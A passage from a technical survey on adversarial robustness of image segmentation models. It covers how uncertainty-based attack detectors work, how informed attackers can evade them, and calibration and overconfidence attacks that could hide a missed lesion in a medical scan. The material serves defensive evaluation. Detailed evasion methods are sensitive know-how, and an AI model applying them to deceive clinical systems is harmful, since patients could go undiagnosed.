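The choice of attack hardly mattered for Croce and colleagues' own model at 4/255, but at 12/255 SegPGD overstated the model's accuracy by 17 points. SEA's three runs take 900 steps in total, compared with 300 for the older attacks. However, masked cross-entropy alone reached 31.5% in 300 steps, so most of the gain comes from better attacks rather than extra computation. SEA includes no black-box attack, and the team acknowledges that it could overrate a model that masks its gradients.

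Halmosi's team went further and ran ten attacks, including an earlier version of SEA, on 22 adversarially trained models at a budget of 8/255. Twelve of the models were trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and under attack the best of these classified only 0.51% of pixels correctly. The DDC-AT result is especially reliable because both teams tested public copies of the model and both reduced its accuracy to zero.

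The evidence on SegPGD-AT, a later recipe, is a little weaker. Halmosi's team measured an mIoU of 0.02 under attack, compared with the 17.0 its developers had reported, but the original model wasn't public, so the team had to train their own version. That version also scored lower on clean images (51.6, compared with a published 74.5). Part of the clean-image gap may come from the scoring, because the original evaluation averaged the predictions for each clean image and its mirror image, which raises the clean score. Halmosi's team had to learn some such details from the code because the papers didn't document them.

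Training on attacked images alone gave some protection but made segmentation of clean images much worse. On Cityscapes, the best such model kept 69.8% of its pixels correct, but its mIoU was about 20 under attack and at most 33 on clean images, about half that of a normally trained network.

The model from Croce's team was the most robust. The team had reported an mIoU of 34.6 for the smaller version at 8/255, and the ten attacks lowered it to 32.8. The small difference suggests SEA had already found most of the errors that gradient-based attacks can find in this model. Halmosi mainly objects to how researchers average the result.

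### What averages hide

Suppose a 512 by 512 slice contains a 1,000-pixel lesion, and an attack makes the model label the whole lesion as healthy tissue. If every other pixel is labeled correctly, the pixel accuracy is still 99.6%, although the Dice score for the lesion is zero.

Pooling images can hide a failure too. The usual mIoU adds up the pixels of each class over the whole test set before dividing. If a model finds all of a 10,000-pixel lesion in one patient's scan but misses a 100-pixel lesion in another's, the pooled IoU for lesions is 10,000/10,100, or 0.99. Scoring each scan separately and averaging gives 0.50, which better reflects that the model missed one patient's lesion.

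For the model above with a pooled mIoU of 32.8 under attack, the average of the per-image scores was only 13.2, although the two figures were close on clean images (72.1 and 74.1). The gap under attack is probably due to the weakness on small objects mentioned earlier, which the attacks often deleted from the label map. Pascal VOC's large share of background pixels (74%) also inflates scores. On the foreground alone, the per-image score fell to 7.3. For most of the other models, the per-image average was higher than the pooled figure, so a paper should report both.

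Averaging an uncertainty map into one number to decide whether a person reviews the scan can hide a warning about a missed lesion. Suppose the entropy of the lesion's 1,000 pixels rises by 0.7 nats, about the maximum for two classes. The mean entropy of a 262,144-pixel image then rises by 0.7 × 1,000/262,144, or about 0.003 nats, and ordinary variation between scans could easily hide a change that small.

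*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of reducing an uncertainty map to a single score, using ten test scenarios that covered tissue slides, lung nodules, microorganisms, street scenes and crops. It measured how well each score separated familiar from unfamiliar images with the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The plain average was close to guessing in six scenarios and ranked last at predicting which segmentations were poor. It did well where the whole map became more uncertain, or where the uncertain region was large, as with malignant lung nodules.

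The alternatives also have flaws. Taking the highest average over any small patch would work for the missed lesion, since the average over a 32-by-32-pixel patch covering a compact lesion would rise by nearly 0.7 nats, but the result depends on the patch size. Averaging only the pixels above a threshold can lower the score when uncertainty rises. With a threshold of 0.7, one pixel at 0.9 and eight at 0.65 give a score of 0.9. If all nine rise by 0.1, the eight also pass the threshold and the score drops to 0.78. If the score averages a fixed share of the most uncertain pixels, cropping out empty background changes it.

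The best methods for finding unfamiliar images were averaging uncertainty over the predicted foreground classes and GMM-All, which combines many scores and measures how unusual the combination is compared with familiar images. GMM-All needs a representative set of familiar images, and it did poorly on one dataset of colon tissue. The best score for predicting poor segmentations was the average uncertainty of the most uncertain pixels, using as many pixels as the model had labelled foreground.

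Guarino and colleagues tested natural changes and ordinary failures, so their ranking may not hold under attack. The top-ranked scores use the predicted label map to choose which pixels to include. If an attack relabels all 1,000 pixels of the lesion as background, the class averages leave those pixels out. If the lesion was the only foreground object, the score that matches the foreground's size has no pixels to average. An attacker could therefore disable these scores without changing the uncertainty map. A patch score doesn't depend on the predicted labels, so it is a sensible second check.

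### What each uncertainty metric tests

Researchers often support a claim about uncertainty with a metric that measures something else. Kahl and colleagues designed the ValUES framework to prevent this. It requires researchers to test directly any claim that a method captures aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, and to examine all four parts of the method: the network, the way it generates predictions, the uncertainty formula and the reduction to one score. Otherwise, a new formula may appear better only because the baseline's uncertainty map was averaged carelessly. Researchers must also evaluate the method on several practical tasks. In Kahl and colleagues' experiments, ensembles were the most dependable across tasks, with test-time augmentation as a less computationally demanding alternative. Networks designed to generate several plausible label maps were best at representing ambiguity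 but poor at predicting failures, so success on one metric is weak evidence of success on another.

**Calibration error** measures how well confidence matches accuracy on average, but not whether uncertainty is higher where the errors are. Suppose 1% of the pixels in a set of scans belong to lesions, and a model gives every pixel a lesion probability of 0.01. It labels every pixel healthy with confidence 0.99 and is right 99% of the time. Its calibration error is zero, yet its uncertainty map is uniform and it never finds a lesion. The ValUES experiments use the average calibration error, which reveals small overconfident regions better because it gives every confidence bin the same weight. For the tumour edge in the first section, this gives an error of 0.15 instead of 0.03.

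**Risk-coverage curves** test whether images with higher uncertainty also have higher error. The researcher discards the most uncertain images first and plots the mean error of the rest, usually 1 − Dice, against the share kept. Suppose three scans have an error of 0.1 and a fourth has 0.9. If the fourth scan has the highest uncertainty, the mean error falls from 0.3 to 0.1 once it is discarded, and the average over the four points of the curve is 0.15. If it has the lowest uncertainty, it is discarded last and the average is 0.52.

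To separate the ranking from the quality of the segmentations, some papers take the area under the curve and subtract the area a perfect ranking would give. The remainder, called E-AURC, is 0 for the good order and 0.37 for the bad one. E-AURC can mislead after an attack, because it is also zero if the attack ruins every scan equally, with an error of 0.9 each, and no order is better than any other. A paper should therefore show the curve itself and test clean and attacked images together. It should also fix the review threshold in advance, because a good ranking alone doesn't determine when a person should review a scan.

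**Correlation with error** tests whether uncertain pixels tend to be wrong. Organ borders usually have the most influence on it, because errors and uncertainty are both concentrated there. Suppose that in a 512 by 512 image the uncertainty map flags 2,000 border pixels, of which 800 are wrong, and misses a 200-pixel lesion that the model labelled as healthy. The correlation is 0.56, which on its own gives a reader no reason to suspect a missed lesion. If the map had flagged the lesion as well, the correlation would have been 0.67.

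**Agreement with annotators** tests whether the uncertainty map is bright where experts draw different outlines. This suits aleatoric uncertainty, provided the test set has several raters per image. It can't validate epistemic uncertainty, because the experts' disagreement depends on the image, not on what the model has learned. Four radiologists may agree completely on a rare lesion that was absent from the training data, where epistemic uncertainty should be high. They may disagree widely at a blurred border of a common type, but epistemic uncertainty should be low there because the model has seen thousands of similar borders. If anything, a close match with annotators would therefore count against an epistemic measure. To test one, Kahl's team use images that differ from the training data in a known way and compute the AUROC for separating them from familiar images by their uncertainty.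 They criticise earlier work for claiming to capture aleatoric uncertainty with a single rater, or epistemic uncertainty without any such shift.

### Why perturbation budgets don't compare directly

Perturbations described as "small" in two papers may differ greatly, because their size may be measured differently. An L∞ budget limits the largest change to any pixel value. An L2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. In a greyscale image of 512 by 512 pixels with values from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 16. The same L2 budget would also allow an attacker to turn about 258 pixels from black to white, which an L∞ budget of 8/255 forbids. Some papers, including Athalye and colleagues', normalise the L2 distance by the size of the image. As a root mean square, the distance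 of 16 becomes 0.031.

Signal-to-noise ratio also depends on how bright the image is. In decibels, it is

10 · log₁₀(mean squared pixel value / mean squared change).

Papers that use the same signal-to-noise ratio on different kinds of image may be testing quite different attacks, because the ratio depends on how bright the image is. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 8/255 gives a ratio of about 24 dB in a photograph with a mean squared value of 0.25, but 10 dB in a mostly black scan with a mean squared value of 0.01. At 24 dB, a uniform change to the scan can be only 1.6/255 per pixel.

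The same L∞ budget can allow different changes in intensity in different CT studies. Software usually maps a chosen window of Hounsfield units (HU), the CT intensity scale, to the range from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 then allows a change of about 13 HU per pixel if the window is 400 HU wide, and about 125 HU if it is 4,000 HU wide. No formula converts one kind of budget into another for every image, so comparing two models fairly requires rerunning both under the same limit.

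### A protocol for reading a paper

1. Write down what the attacker knows, the norm, the budget and the intensity range. For a scan, convert the budget into the scanner's own units.
2. Look for at least two white-box attacks with losses made for segmentation, run until more steps stop helping, and for one attack that uses no gradients. The paper should keep the worst result for each image.
3. Check the curve of damage against budget. It should rise steadily and end in complete failure, and iterative attacks should beat FGSM at every point.
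4. If any part of the system is random, find out how many samples the attack averaged per step and whether more samples made it stronger. If any part lacks a useful derivative, look for an attack that works around it.
5. If uncertainty is the safeguard, look for an attack on the labels and the uncertainty score together, with the review threshold set beforehand on clean images.
6. Find the results per image and for the smallest objects that matter, and check how the authors reduced each uncertainty map to a single score.
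7. Match the metric to the claim: several raters for aleatoric uncertainty, a known shift for epistemic uncertainty, a risk-coverage curve for referral to a person, and calibration error for the probabilities themselves.
8. Compare the defended model with the same network, trained on the same data, without the defence.

A gap at any of steps 2 to 5 leaves the model's robustness unknown. It doesn't prove that the model is weak, but nobody should rely on the model against a deliberate attacker.

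## Does uncertainty reveal an attack, or can the attacker control it too?

An attack flips a pixel's label by pushing its probabilities past the point where two classes are equally likely. Entropy is high around that point, and an attacker who keeps the perturbation small often stops close to it. Some researchers therefore treat an image as suspect when the network's uncertainty is unusually high.

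The idea of using uncertainty to detect attacks comes from image classification. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) combined each image's uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout with a measure of how unusual the network's internal features were. In some tests, the combination separated attacked images from clean and randomly noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.9 or more.

### An alarm for street scenes

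Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, brought the idea to segmentation. Maag and colleagues then tested it in 2024 on more attacks and newer networks. Their detector uses only the probabilities that the segmentation network outputs anyway, so it needs no extra runs and no change to the network. It computes three measures at each pixel:

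- the entropy, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1
- the variation ratio, which is 1 minus the highest class probability
- the probability margin, which is the highest class probability minus the second highest.

The pixel at the edge of the pedestrian's shoe in the first section has probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. Its variation ratio is 0.45 and its margin is 0.25. With the 19 classes that researchers usually score on Cityscapes, its scaled entropy is 0.33.

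The detector uses 22 numbers per image, made up of the average of each measure over the whole image and the mean probability of each class. The class means reflect the mix of classes in the scene, so they can expose an attack that makes the network label most of a street as "building", even if the network is confident in those labels.

Maag and colleagues compared several ways of using these numbers to decide whether an image has been attacked. The simplest sets a threshold on the mean entropy alone. A one-class support vector machine learns the region that clean images occupy and flags anything outside it, and another method does the same with an ellipsoid fitted around the clean images. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the 22 numbers and needs both clean and attacked images for training. The team trained it on only one weak attack, a targeted FGSM with a budget of 2/255, to test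 whether it would recognise attacks not included in its training. They also trained a small network on the full entropy map.

Attacks that changed more labels were usually easier to detect. Detection improved as the FGSM budget increased. It was better on the convolutional network PIDNet, which the attacks damaged badly, than on DeepLabv3+, which is also convolutional. It was worse on the two transformers, SETR and SegFormer, whose labels often changed less. Even a threshold on mean entropy worked well in many cases, which fits Guarino and colleagues' finding that a plain average works when the whole map becomes more uncertain.

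Untargeted iterative FGSM was the important exception. Although it is a strong attack, the detectors did poorly against it on DeepLabv3+. The network divided the attacked images into large regions of only a few classes, often with low uncertainty. The attack's objective did not include lowering uncertainty, but many small steps that increase the loss can push pixels well past the boundary between classes, where the network misclassifies them with high confidence.

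Some targeted attacks were designed to make the network output the label map of a different street. ALMA prox and DAG achieved this but left patches of high uncertainty, so the detectors flagged them more often than PGD or a universal perturbation, which left smaller uncertain areas.

Attacks that deleted all the cars or pedestrians changed few labels, but the detection AUROC on DeepLabv3+ was still between 0.8 and 1. A change confined to a small object would hardly move an image-wide average, so the perturbation probably disturbed the rest of the image as well. In Maag and Fischer's first version, the universal pattern that removed pedestrians could change each pixel value by up to 10% of the range, about 25/255. A smaller perturbation, fitted to one image, might be much harder to detect.

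No detector was best on every network. Logistic regression was clearly best on the transformers, but on DDRNet, another convolutional network, the detectors trained only on clean images did better. The logistic detector apparently learned little from the weak training attack about how the other attacks affect that network.

Detection accuracy averaged 89.36% across attacks and networks. This figure is optimistic because it uses the best of 40 thresholds, which Maag and colleagues could identify only by knowing which images were attacked. They also measured the share of attacks detected when 5% of clean images were wrongly flagged, which is closer to practical use.

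### What an 89% alarm is worth

Even if a deployed detector reached 89%, nearly all its alarms could be false. Suppose it catches 89% of attacked images and correctly passes 89% of clean ones, and that one image in 10,000 has been attacked. Among a million images, 100 are attacked and 999,900 are clean. The alarm goes off for 89 of the attacked images and for 109,989 of the clean ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

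89 / (89 + 109,989) ≈ 0.08%,

or about one in 1,240. A camera recording ten frames per second would produce about one false alarm every second, and in a hospital each one would take up a specialist's time.

The lack of an alarm is more informative. Only 11 of the 889,922 images without an alarm are attacked, so the probability of an attack falls from 0.01% to about 0.0012%.

The alarm is more useful when attacks are more common. With one attacked image in 100, about 7.6% of alarms indicate a real attack. But nobody can reliably estimate how common deliberate attacks are, since an attacker chooses when to attack.

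For half the alarms to be real at the original rate, the detector could raise a false alarm on at most about one in 11,200 clean images. Cityscapes has 500 validation images, so a single false alarm among them is a rate of 0.2%, more than 20 times too high. To verify a rate of one in 11,200, a developer would need tens of thousands of clean images from the camera or scanner in question.

### Attackers who know about the alarm

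Neither Maag and Fischer's paper nor the 2024 paper tests an attack that tries to fool the detector. Maag and Fischer allow the attacker full access to the segmentation network but assume that the detector is "kept secret or not attacked", and the 2024 paper also assumes a private detector. Maag and colleagues mention orthogonal PGD, a PGD variant that other researchers built to evade detectors, but do not include it in their experiments.

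The detector would be hard to keep secret. Maag and Fischer published their code, so only the trained weights and the threshold could stay private. An attacker who has the segmentation network can compute the detector's 22 inputs for any image. If the system also displays the logistic detector's probability, each image gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights, and about two dozen suitable images are enough to solve for them. If it displays only "alarm" or "no alarm", the attacker needs more images. The attacker could also train a substitute detector on the same public street scenes and attack that.

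Earlier work on classifiers gives good reason to expect such attacks to succeed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten proposed detectors they examined by choosing a suitable attack loss for each. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) recounts that one of these, the dropout detector, had caught 96% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with false alarms on 1% of clean images. Carlini and Wagner's adapted attack flipped the label and stayed below the alarm threshold 98% of the time, but needed a notably large perturbation.

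The toy network from the second section shows why the attacker needs the extra budget. One tumour pixel has a logit of 2.2, which means a tumour probability of 0.90 and an entropy of 0.32 nats. The alarm goes off above 0.5 nats. Each 1/255 of budget lets the attacker lower the logit by 45/255, or about 0.18.

| Budget | Tumour probability | Label | Entropy (nats) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Tumour | 0.32 | No |
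| 12/255 | 0.52 | Tumour | 0.69 | Yes |
| 13/255 | 0.48 | Healthy | 0.69 | Yes |
| 20/255 | 0.21 | Healthy | 0.51 | Yes |
| 21/255 | 0.18 | Healthy | 0.47 | No |

Without an alarm, the attacker needs a budget of 13/255 to flip the label. With one, the attacker needs 21/255, about 60% more, because any smaller change that flips the label also sets off the alarm. An attacker who uses the full 21/255 can still flip the label, and the output shows no sign of uncertainty.

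*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) takes several lessons from Carlini and Wagner, including that randomness in a defence can increase the distortion an attacker needs. The other lessons include that researchers should report false alarms as well as detections, and test on more than MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits.

Another attack on classifiers, which Ledda and colleagues call "High-Confidence Low-Uncertainty", has a stricter goal. The attacker tries to push the confidence in a wrong class above 95% while keeping the uncertainty no higher than that of the original image. An alarm triggered only by raised uncertainty can't catch an attack that achieves this.

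### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

Some attackers may not care whether the labels are right. Ledda and colleagues describe an attacker whose target is the uncertainty score that a person or another program relies on. The attacker searches for a perturbation δ within the budget that minimises

γ · U(x + δ),

where U is the uncertainty of the altered image. With γ = 1, this is an overconfidence attack, which hides warnings that the user should see. With γ = −1, it is an underconfidence attack, which makes the system doubt everything, so that its users ignore it or waste time checking good results.

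Unlike a predicted label, an uncertainty score has no reference value that could show it to be wrong in a single image. Ledda and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful if, over many images, it breaks the statistical link between high uncertainty and error.

Their experiments cover overconfidence only, and use three attacks on models that make several predictions per image.

**The minimum-variance attack** makes the predictions agree. For S dropout runs with probability vectors f(1) to f(S), it minimises

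V = (1/S) Σ ‖f(s)‖² − ‖(1/S) Σ f(s)‖²,

the mean squared length of the vectors minus the squared length of their mean. In practice, the team minimised the logarithm of V. The derivative of log V is the derivative of V divided by V, so it doesn't fade as quickly when the runs already nearly agree.

**The auto-target attack** follows Carlini and Wagner and raises the average probability of the most likely wrong class. Uncertainty rises while the predictions cross the decision boundary, then falls as the runs settle on the wrong class, so an attacker who stops at the first wrong label stops while uncertainty is still high. Ledda and colleagues got lower uncertainty by saving the least uncertain image found at any step, whether or not its label was wrong.

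**The stabilising attack** raises the average probability of the class the model already predicts. The prediction does not have to cross a decision boundary, so the uncertainty can fall from the start.

The minimum-variance attack can leave entropy high. If every dropout run gives a pixel a tumour probability of 0.6, the variance is already zero, so this attack has nothing to reduce, although the entropy is 0.673 nats. The stabilising attack would continue, and if it raised every run to 0.95, the entropy would drop to 0.199 nats while the variance stayed at zero.

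In experiments on CIFAR-10, the stabilising attack lowered both entropy and variance more than the other two attacks did. Neither it nor the minimum-variance attack reduced accuracy. The team then mixed 600 familiar images with 900 from classes the model had never seen, and applied the attack to the unfamiliar ones. As the allowed perturbation grew towards 8/255, several methods' uncertainty scores became so distorted that a user rejecting the most uncertain images would have discarded familiar ones first.

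An underconfidence attack needs a different target. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, minimise the cross-entropy to an even split between all K classes,

−(1/K) Σ ln p(k),

which is lowest when every class has probability 1/K. The gap between the highest and lowest uncertainty that an attacker can reach within a budget is their measure of vulnerability, the "uncertainty span".

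With two classes, an underconfidence attack never needs a larger perturbation than flipping the label does, because entropy peaks at the boundary between the classes. In the toy network, a perturbation of 12/255 was enough to raise the pixel's entropy almost to the maximum while the label stayed correct.

### Why object edges resist, and how to remove them

Ledda and colleagues also attacked a trained segmentation network on photographs from Pascal VOC. They added dropout to the network at a rate of 0.1 and ran PGD for 100 steps with a budget of 2/255, averaging over 20 dropout samples. The minimum-variance attack lowered the epistemic uncertainty overall, but it remained high in a line around the objects.

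They suggest that uncertainty is hard to remove at an edge because the network has to change its prediction abruptly there. The conflict between neighbouring pixels described in the second section offers a more detailed explanation. Suppose pixel A lies just inside a tumour with a logit of 0.8, and its neighbour B lies just outside with a logit of −0.8. To make both labels look certain, the attacker has to raise A's logit and lower B's, but if all the toy filter's weights are +5, changing an input that A and B share moves both logits the same way. That leaves only the inputs they don't share, and with these a budget of 8/255 lowers A's entropy from 0.62 to 0.53 nats. If A were deep inside the tumour, where its neighbours' logits also have to rise, the same budget would lower its entropy to 0.32 nats.

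The team's solution was to get rid of the edges. Their uniform segmentation attack pushes every pixel towards one class c by minimising

−Σ ln p(z, c), summed over all pixels z,

where p(z, c) is the probability of class c at pixel z. They recommend the class that already covers most of the label map, usually the background. The attack then has the fewest labels to flip, and the many background pixels make it easier to pull the remaining ones along.

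In the published results, this attack lowered both the epistemic and the aleatoric uncertainty at every pixel, including the old edges. A similar attack that pushed pixels towards a wrong class changed the labels over a large area but didn't reduce the uncertainty nearly as much. The evidence is only uncertainty maps for two photographs, with no average over the dataset, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

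The result is still worrying for medical images, where most pixels are usually background. In the earlier example of a 1,000-pixel lesion in a 512 by 512 slice, the attacker would have to flip only 0.4% of the labels. The output would then show no lesion and little uncertainty anywhere, as it would for a healthy patient.

### Corrupting confidence while the labels stay the same

The uniform attack changes labels, so someone who checks accuracy against reference segmentations could notice it. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, designed an attack that such a check would miss. For each image, it works as follows:

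1. Compute the derivative of the model's confidence in its predicted class with respect to the image.
2. If the prediction is correct, take one step of size ε that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, take a step that raises it.
3. If the step changes the label, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If the label still changes, leave the image as it was.

The attack makes the model more confident in its wrong predictions than in its correct ones, so abstaining when confidence is low discards correct predictions and keeps errors. In a white-box test on ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.005 (about 1.3/255), EfficientNetB0's accuracy stayed at 77.67%, but almost all of the 20% of predictions with the highest confidence were wrong after the attack. This is close to the worst possible result, because only 22.33% of all predictions were wrong.

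Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a built-in option to abstain. On CIFAR-10, one version had an error rate of 0.67% on the images it accepted. Under an attack with ε = 0.005, that rate rose to 8.29%, although overall accuracy stayed at 93.54%.

The smallest successful budgets may be less practical than they look. At ε = 0.0005, the white-box attack seriously damaged EfficientNetB0's ranking. But this change is about an eighth of one step on the scale from 0 to 255, so saving the altered photograph in the usual 8-bit format would round it away. The attacker would have to alter the image after the software has converted it to decimal numbers. CT scans store finer gradations. With a window of 4,000 HU, the same ε is a change of 2 HU, which whole-number HU values can record.

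The attacker also has to know which predictions are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model as a guide, or ignoring the truth and raising confidence only for labels that benefit the attacker. In segmentation, the second option could mean raising confidence wherever the network already predicts "healthy tissue". This would hide the warnings over every missed lesion without the attacker having to find them. Galil and El-Yaniv tested only classifiers, so the budget needed to do this across a whole scan is unknown.

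### Calibration attacks

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, used four attacks to study how far an attacker can separate confidence from accuracy, again without changing any labels. The underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up, while the overconfidence attack raises the predicted class's probability towards 1. The maximum miscalibration attack uses underconfidence on correct predictions and overconfidence on wrong ones, as Galil and El-Yaniv do. The random confidence attack draws a target confidence for each image, so its scores are less extreme and may attract less attention.

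The maximum possible damage follows from a short calculation. Let q be the model's accuracy and K the number of classes. The wrong predictions, a share 1 − q of the total, have an accuracy of 0 and can reach a confidence of 1, so they contribute 1 − q to the expected calibration error. The correct ones have an accuracy of 1, and their confidence can fall to about 1/K before the label changes, so they contribute q(1 − 1/K). Together this gives

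maximum calibration error = 1 − q/K.

With 100 classes and an accuracy of 0.881, the limit is 0.991. A tumour map with two classes and 99% of its pixels correct has a limit of 0.505, because the winning label always has a confidence of at least one half. This lower limit doesn't protect the patient, because the wrong 1% of pixels could be the lesion, and all of them could still reach a confidence near 1.

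The table shows black-box results for a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on German traffic signs. The attacker could see the model's output probabilities but not its parameters. Accuracy stayed at 88.1% on CIFAR-100 and 97.2% on the traffic signs.

| Attack | Calibration error, CIFAR-100 | Mean confidence, CIFAR-100 | Calibration error, traffic signs | Mean confidence, traffic signs |
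|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | 0.019 | 0.980 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 0.396 | 0.591 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 0.029 | 0.998 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 0.597 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.399 | 0.599 |

The overconfidence attack looks almost harmless when judged by calibration error alone, and a developer who monitors only that measure could mistake the attack for an improvement. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the attack lowered calibration error from 0.035 to 0.028. The model was right 96.6% of the time but had a mean confidence of only 93.6%, so raising every score brought the average closer to the accuracy. But the attack also removes the warning from the few wrong predictions, which is where a user needs it.

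Lowering a model's confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images that ResNet-50 classified with a confidence near 0.9, the attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by about ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by a similar amount. The softmax function explains much of this difference. With two classes, lowering confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 means moving the logit by 0.81, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 means moving the logit by 2.40.

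Obadinma and colleagues also tested three detectors that don't rely on the output's uncertainty. Local intrinsic dimensionality uses the spacing of an image's internal features relative to those of other images. Mahalanobis distance measures how far those features lie from a class's usual values, and SpectralDefense checks for unusual frequencies. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-100. An "ordinary" attack is one that changes the label.

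| Attack | Local intrinsic dimensionality | Mahalanobis distance | SpectralDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, ordinary | 0.901 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Black-box, underconfidence | 0.542 | 0.902 | 0.705 |
| Black-box, overconfidence | 0.639 | 0.781 | 0.523 |
| White-box, ordinary | 0.937 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| White-box, underconfidence | 0.645 | 0.831 | 0.749 |
| White-box, overconfidence | 0.887 | 0.967 | 0.942 |

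Several detectors performed close to chance against the black-box calibration attacks. But the white-box overconfidence attack remained fairly easy to detect, and on traffic signs no detector scored below 0.87 against any of the white-box calibration attacks. So calibration attacks are harder to detect than ordinary ones, but they can still be detected. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detectors, and Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that one that was would be harder to detect.

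The team proposed two defences. Calibration attack adversarial training trains the network on underconfidence and overconfidence examples. Compression scaling leaves the network unchanged and moves low confidence scores into a higher, narrower range. For example, it might map the range from 0.4 to 0.6 onto 0.8 to 0.9, so a confidence of 0.55 becomes 0.875.

Compression scaling assumes that the model is usually right, so a low confidence score is more likely to come from an attack than from a real error. It is a poor fit for segmentation used with human review, because it would make a network that is unsure whether a region is healthy look much more certain, even without an attack. Obadinma and colleagues conclude from the calibration errors after attack that the defences they tested, including their own two, still have significant limitations.

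### Which attackers can an uncertainty alarm catch?

The uncertainty alarm works best when the attacker runs a standard attack without knowing about the alarm and has a perturbation budget too small to push pixels far past the boundary between classes. It may also catch an attacker who tries to impose a label map that the network can't produce with confidence, such as the map of another street. It is unreliable against strong iterative attacks, even when the attacker doesn't know about it, as the results for untargeted iterative FGSM showed. In that case, inspecting the label map may help more, because a street scene labelled with only two or three classes is obviously wrong.

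An informed attacker who can make a large enough perturbation can change the labels and keep the uncertainty low. Developers should therefore attack both outputs together and measure how much larger the perturbation must be to avoid the alarm. If the increase is similar to the toy network's, from 13/255 to 21/255, the alarm is useful only if the larger change would be visible or technically difficult to make.

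An alarm based on high uncertainty gives no protection when the attacker wants to hide an error that the network already makes. The attack leaves the labels unchanged and lowers the uncertainty so that the alarm doesn't go off. An underconfidence attack instead sets off the alarm on good segmentations. The user then knows that something is unusual, but can't tell from the score whether the image is difficult or someone has altered it.

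A detector can also flag unusually low uncertainty. The one-class methods do this to some extent, because they learn a typical range instead of a maximum. This would make the crudest overconfidence attacks easier to detect, although a scan of a healthy patient may also have very low uncertainty. An attacker who knows the typical range can keep the uncertainty within it.

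## Do Bayesian models, ensembles and test-time averaging hold up better?

An attacker who can control the labels and uncertainty of one network may find it harder to control several at once. Ensembles, Bayesian networks and test-time augmentation all combine several predictions, and many researchers expect the average to resist attacks better than a single prediction.

A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. A prior distribution describes which weights are plausible before training, and the training data turn it into a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. For an image x, the prediction is an average over the posterior:

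p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw,

where D is the training data and w stands for all the weights. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a deep network, so practical methods approximate it, often by drawing several sets of weights and averaging their predictions. Monte Carlo dropout is one such approximation.

### How averaging can cancel an attack

Suppose two neighbouring pixels have equal values in every training scan. One trained network may give the left pixel a weight of +5 and the right pixel −5, and another may swap these weights. The two contributions cancel on the training scans in both networks, so the data don't favour either. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower the first network's logit by 10 × 8/255, or 0.31, by darkening the left pixel and brightening the right one. The same change raises the second network's logit by 0.31, so the average of the two logits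 stays the same.

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proved that a similar cancellation happens under ideal conditions. They assumed a very large Bayesian network, unlimited training data, and training images that lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images, as the scans with equal neighbours do. A single network can be vulnerable to changes that move an image off this surface. Over the posterior, these vulnerabilities average out, and the derivative that an attacker would follow shrinks to zero. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) adds that this can happen even if every network drawn from the posterior is vulnerable, and extends the claim to attacks that use no gradients.

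With only a few networks, the cancellation is incomplete. If each of five networks has one of the two weight orders at random, the attacker can choose the change that lowers the logit in the majority of them. Averaged over the possible draws, the ensemble's mean logit then falls 37.5% as far as a single network's would, compared with about 18% for 20 networks. An attacker would need roughly 2.7 times the budget for the same effect on the five-member ensemble, so the protection is useful but far from complete.

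Even this gain depends on the networks having independent weaknesses. Networks trained on the same scans can share weaknesses, and those don't cancel out. In Malik and colleagues' benchmark, frequency changes computed on one network lowered the scores of five others by an average of 43 points on abdominal CT.

### Did the experiments support the theory?

Carbone and colleagues also attacked Bayesian networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), and the networks kept nearly all their accuracy. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the published code and found that the attacks had failed because of errors in the test.

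The code averaged the gradients of the sampled networks when it should have attacked their averaged prediction. Some logits were so large that they overflowed, leaving many images with a gradient of zero. The code also applied softmax to outputs that were already probabilities. With two classes, this turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.71 and distorts the loss. The table shows accuracy on MNIST before and after Feng and colleagues corrected these errors. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the standard reference method for sampling a posterior. Variational inference needs less computation and fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

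| Method and attack | Originally reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, PGD with 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference, PGD with 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.1% |

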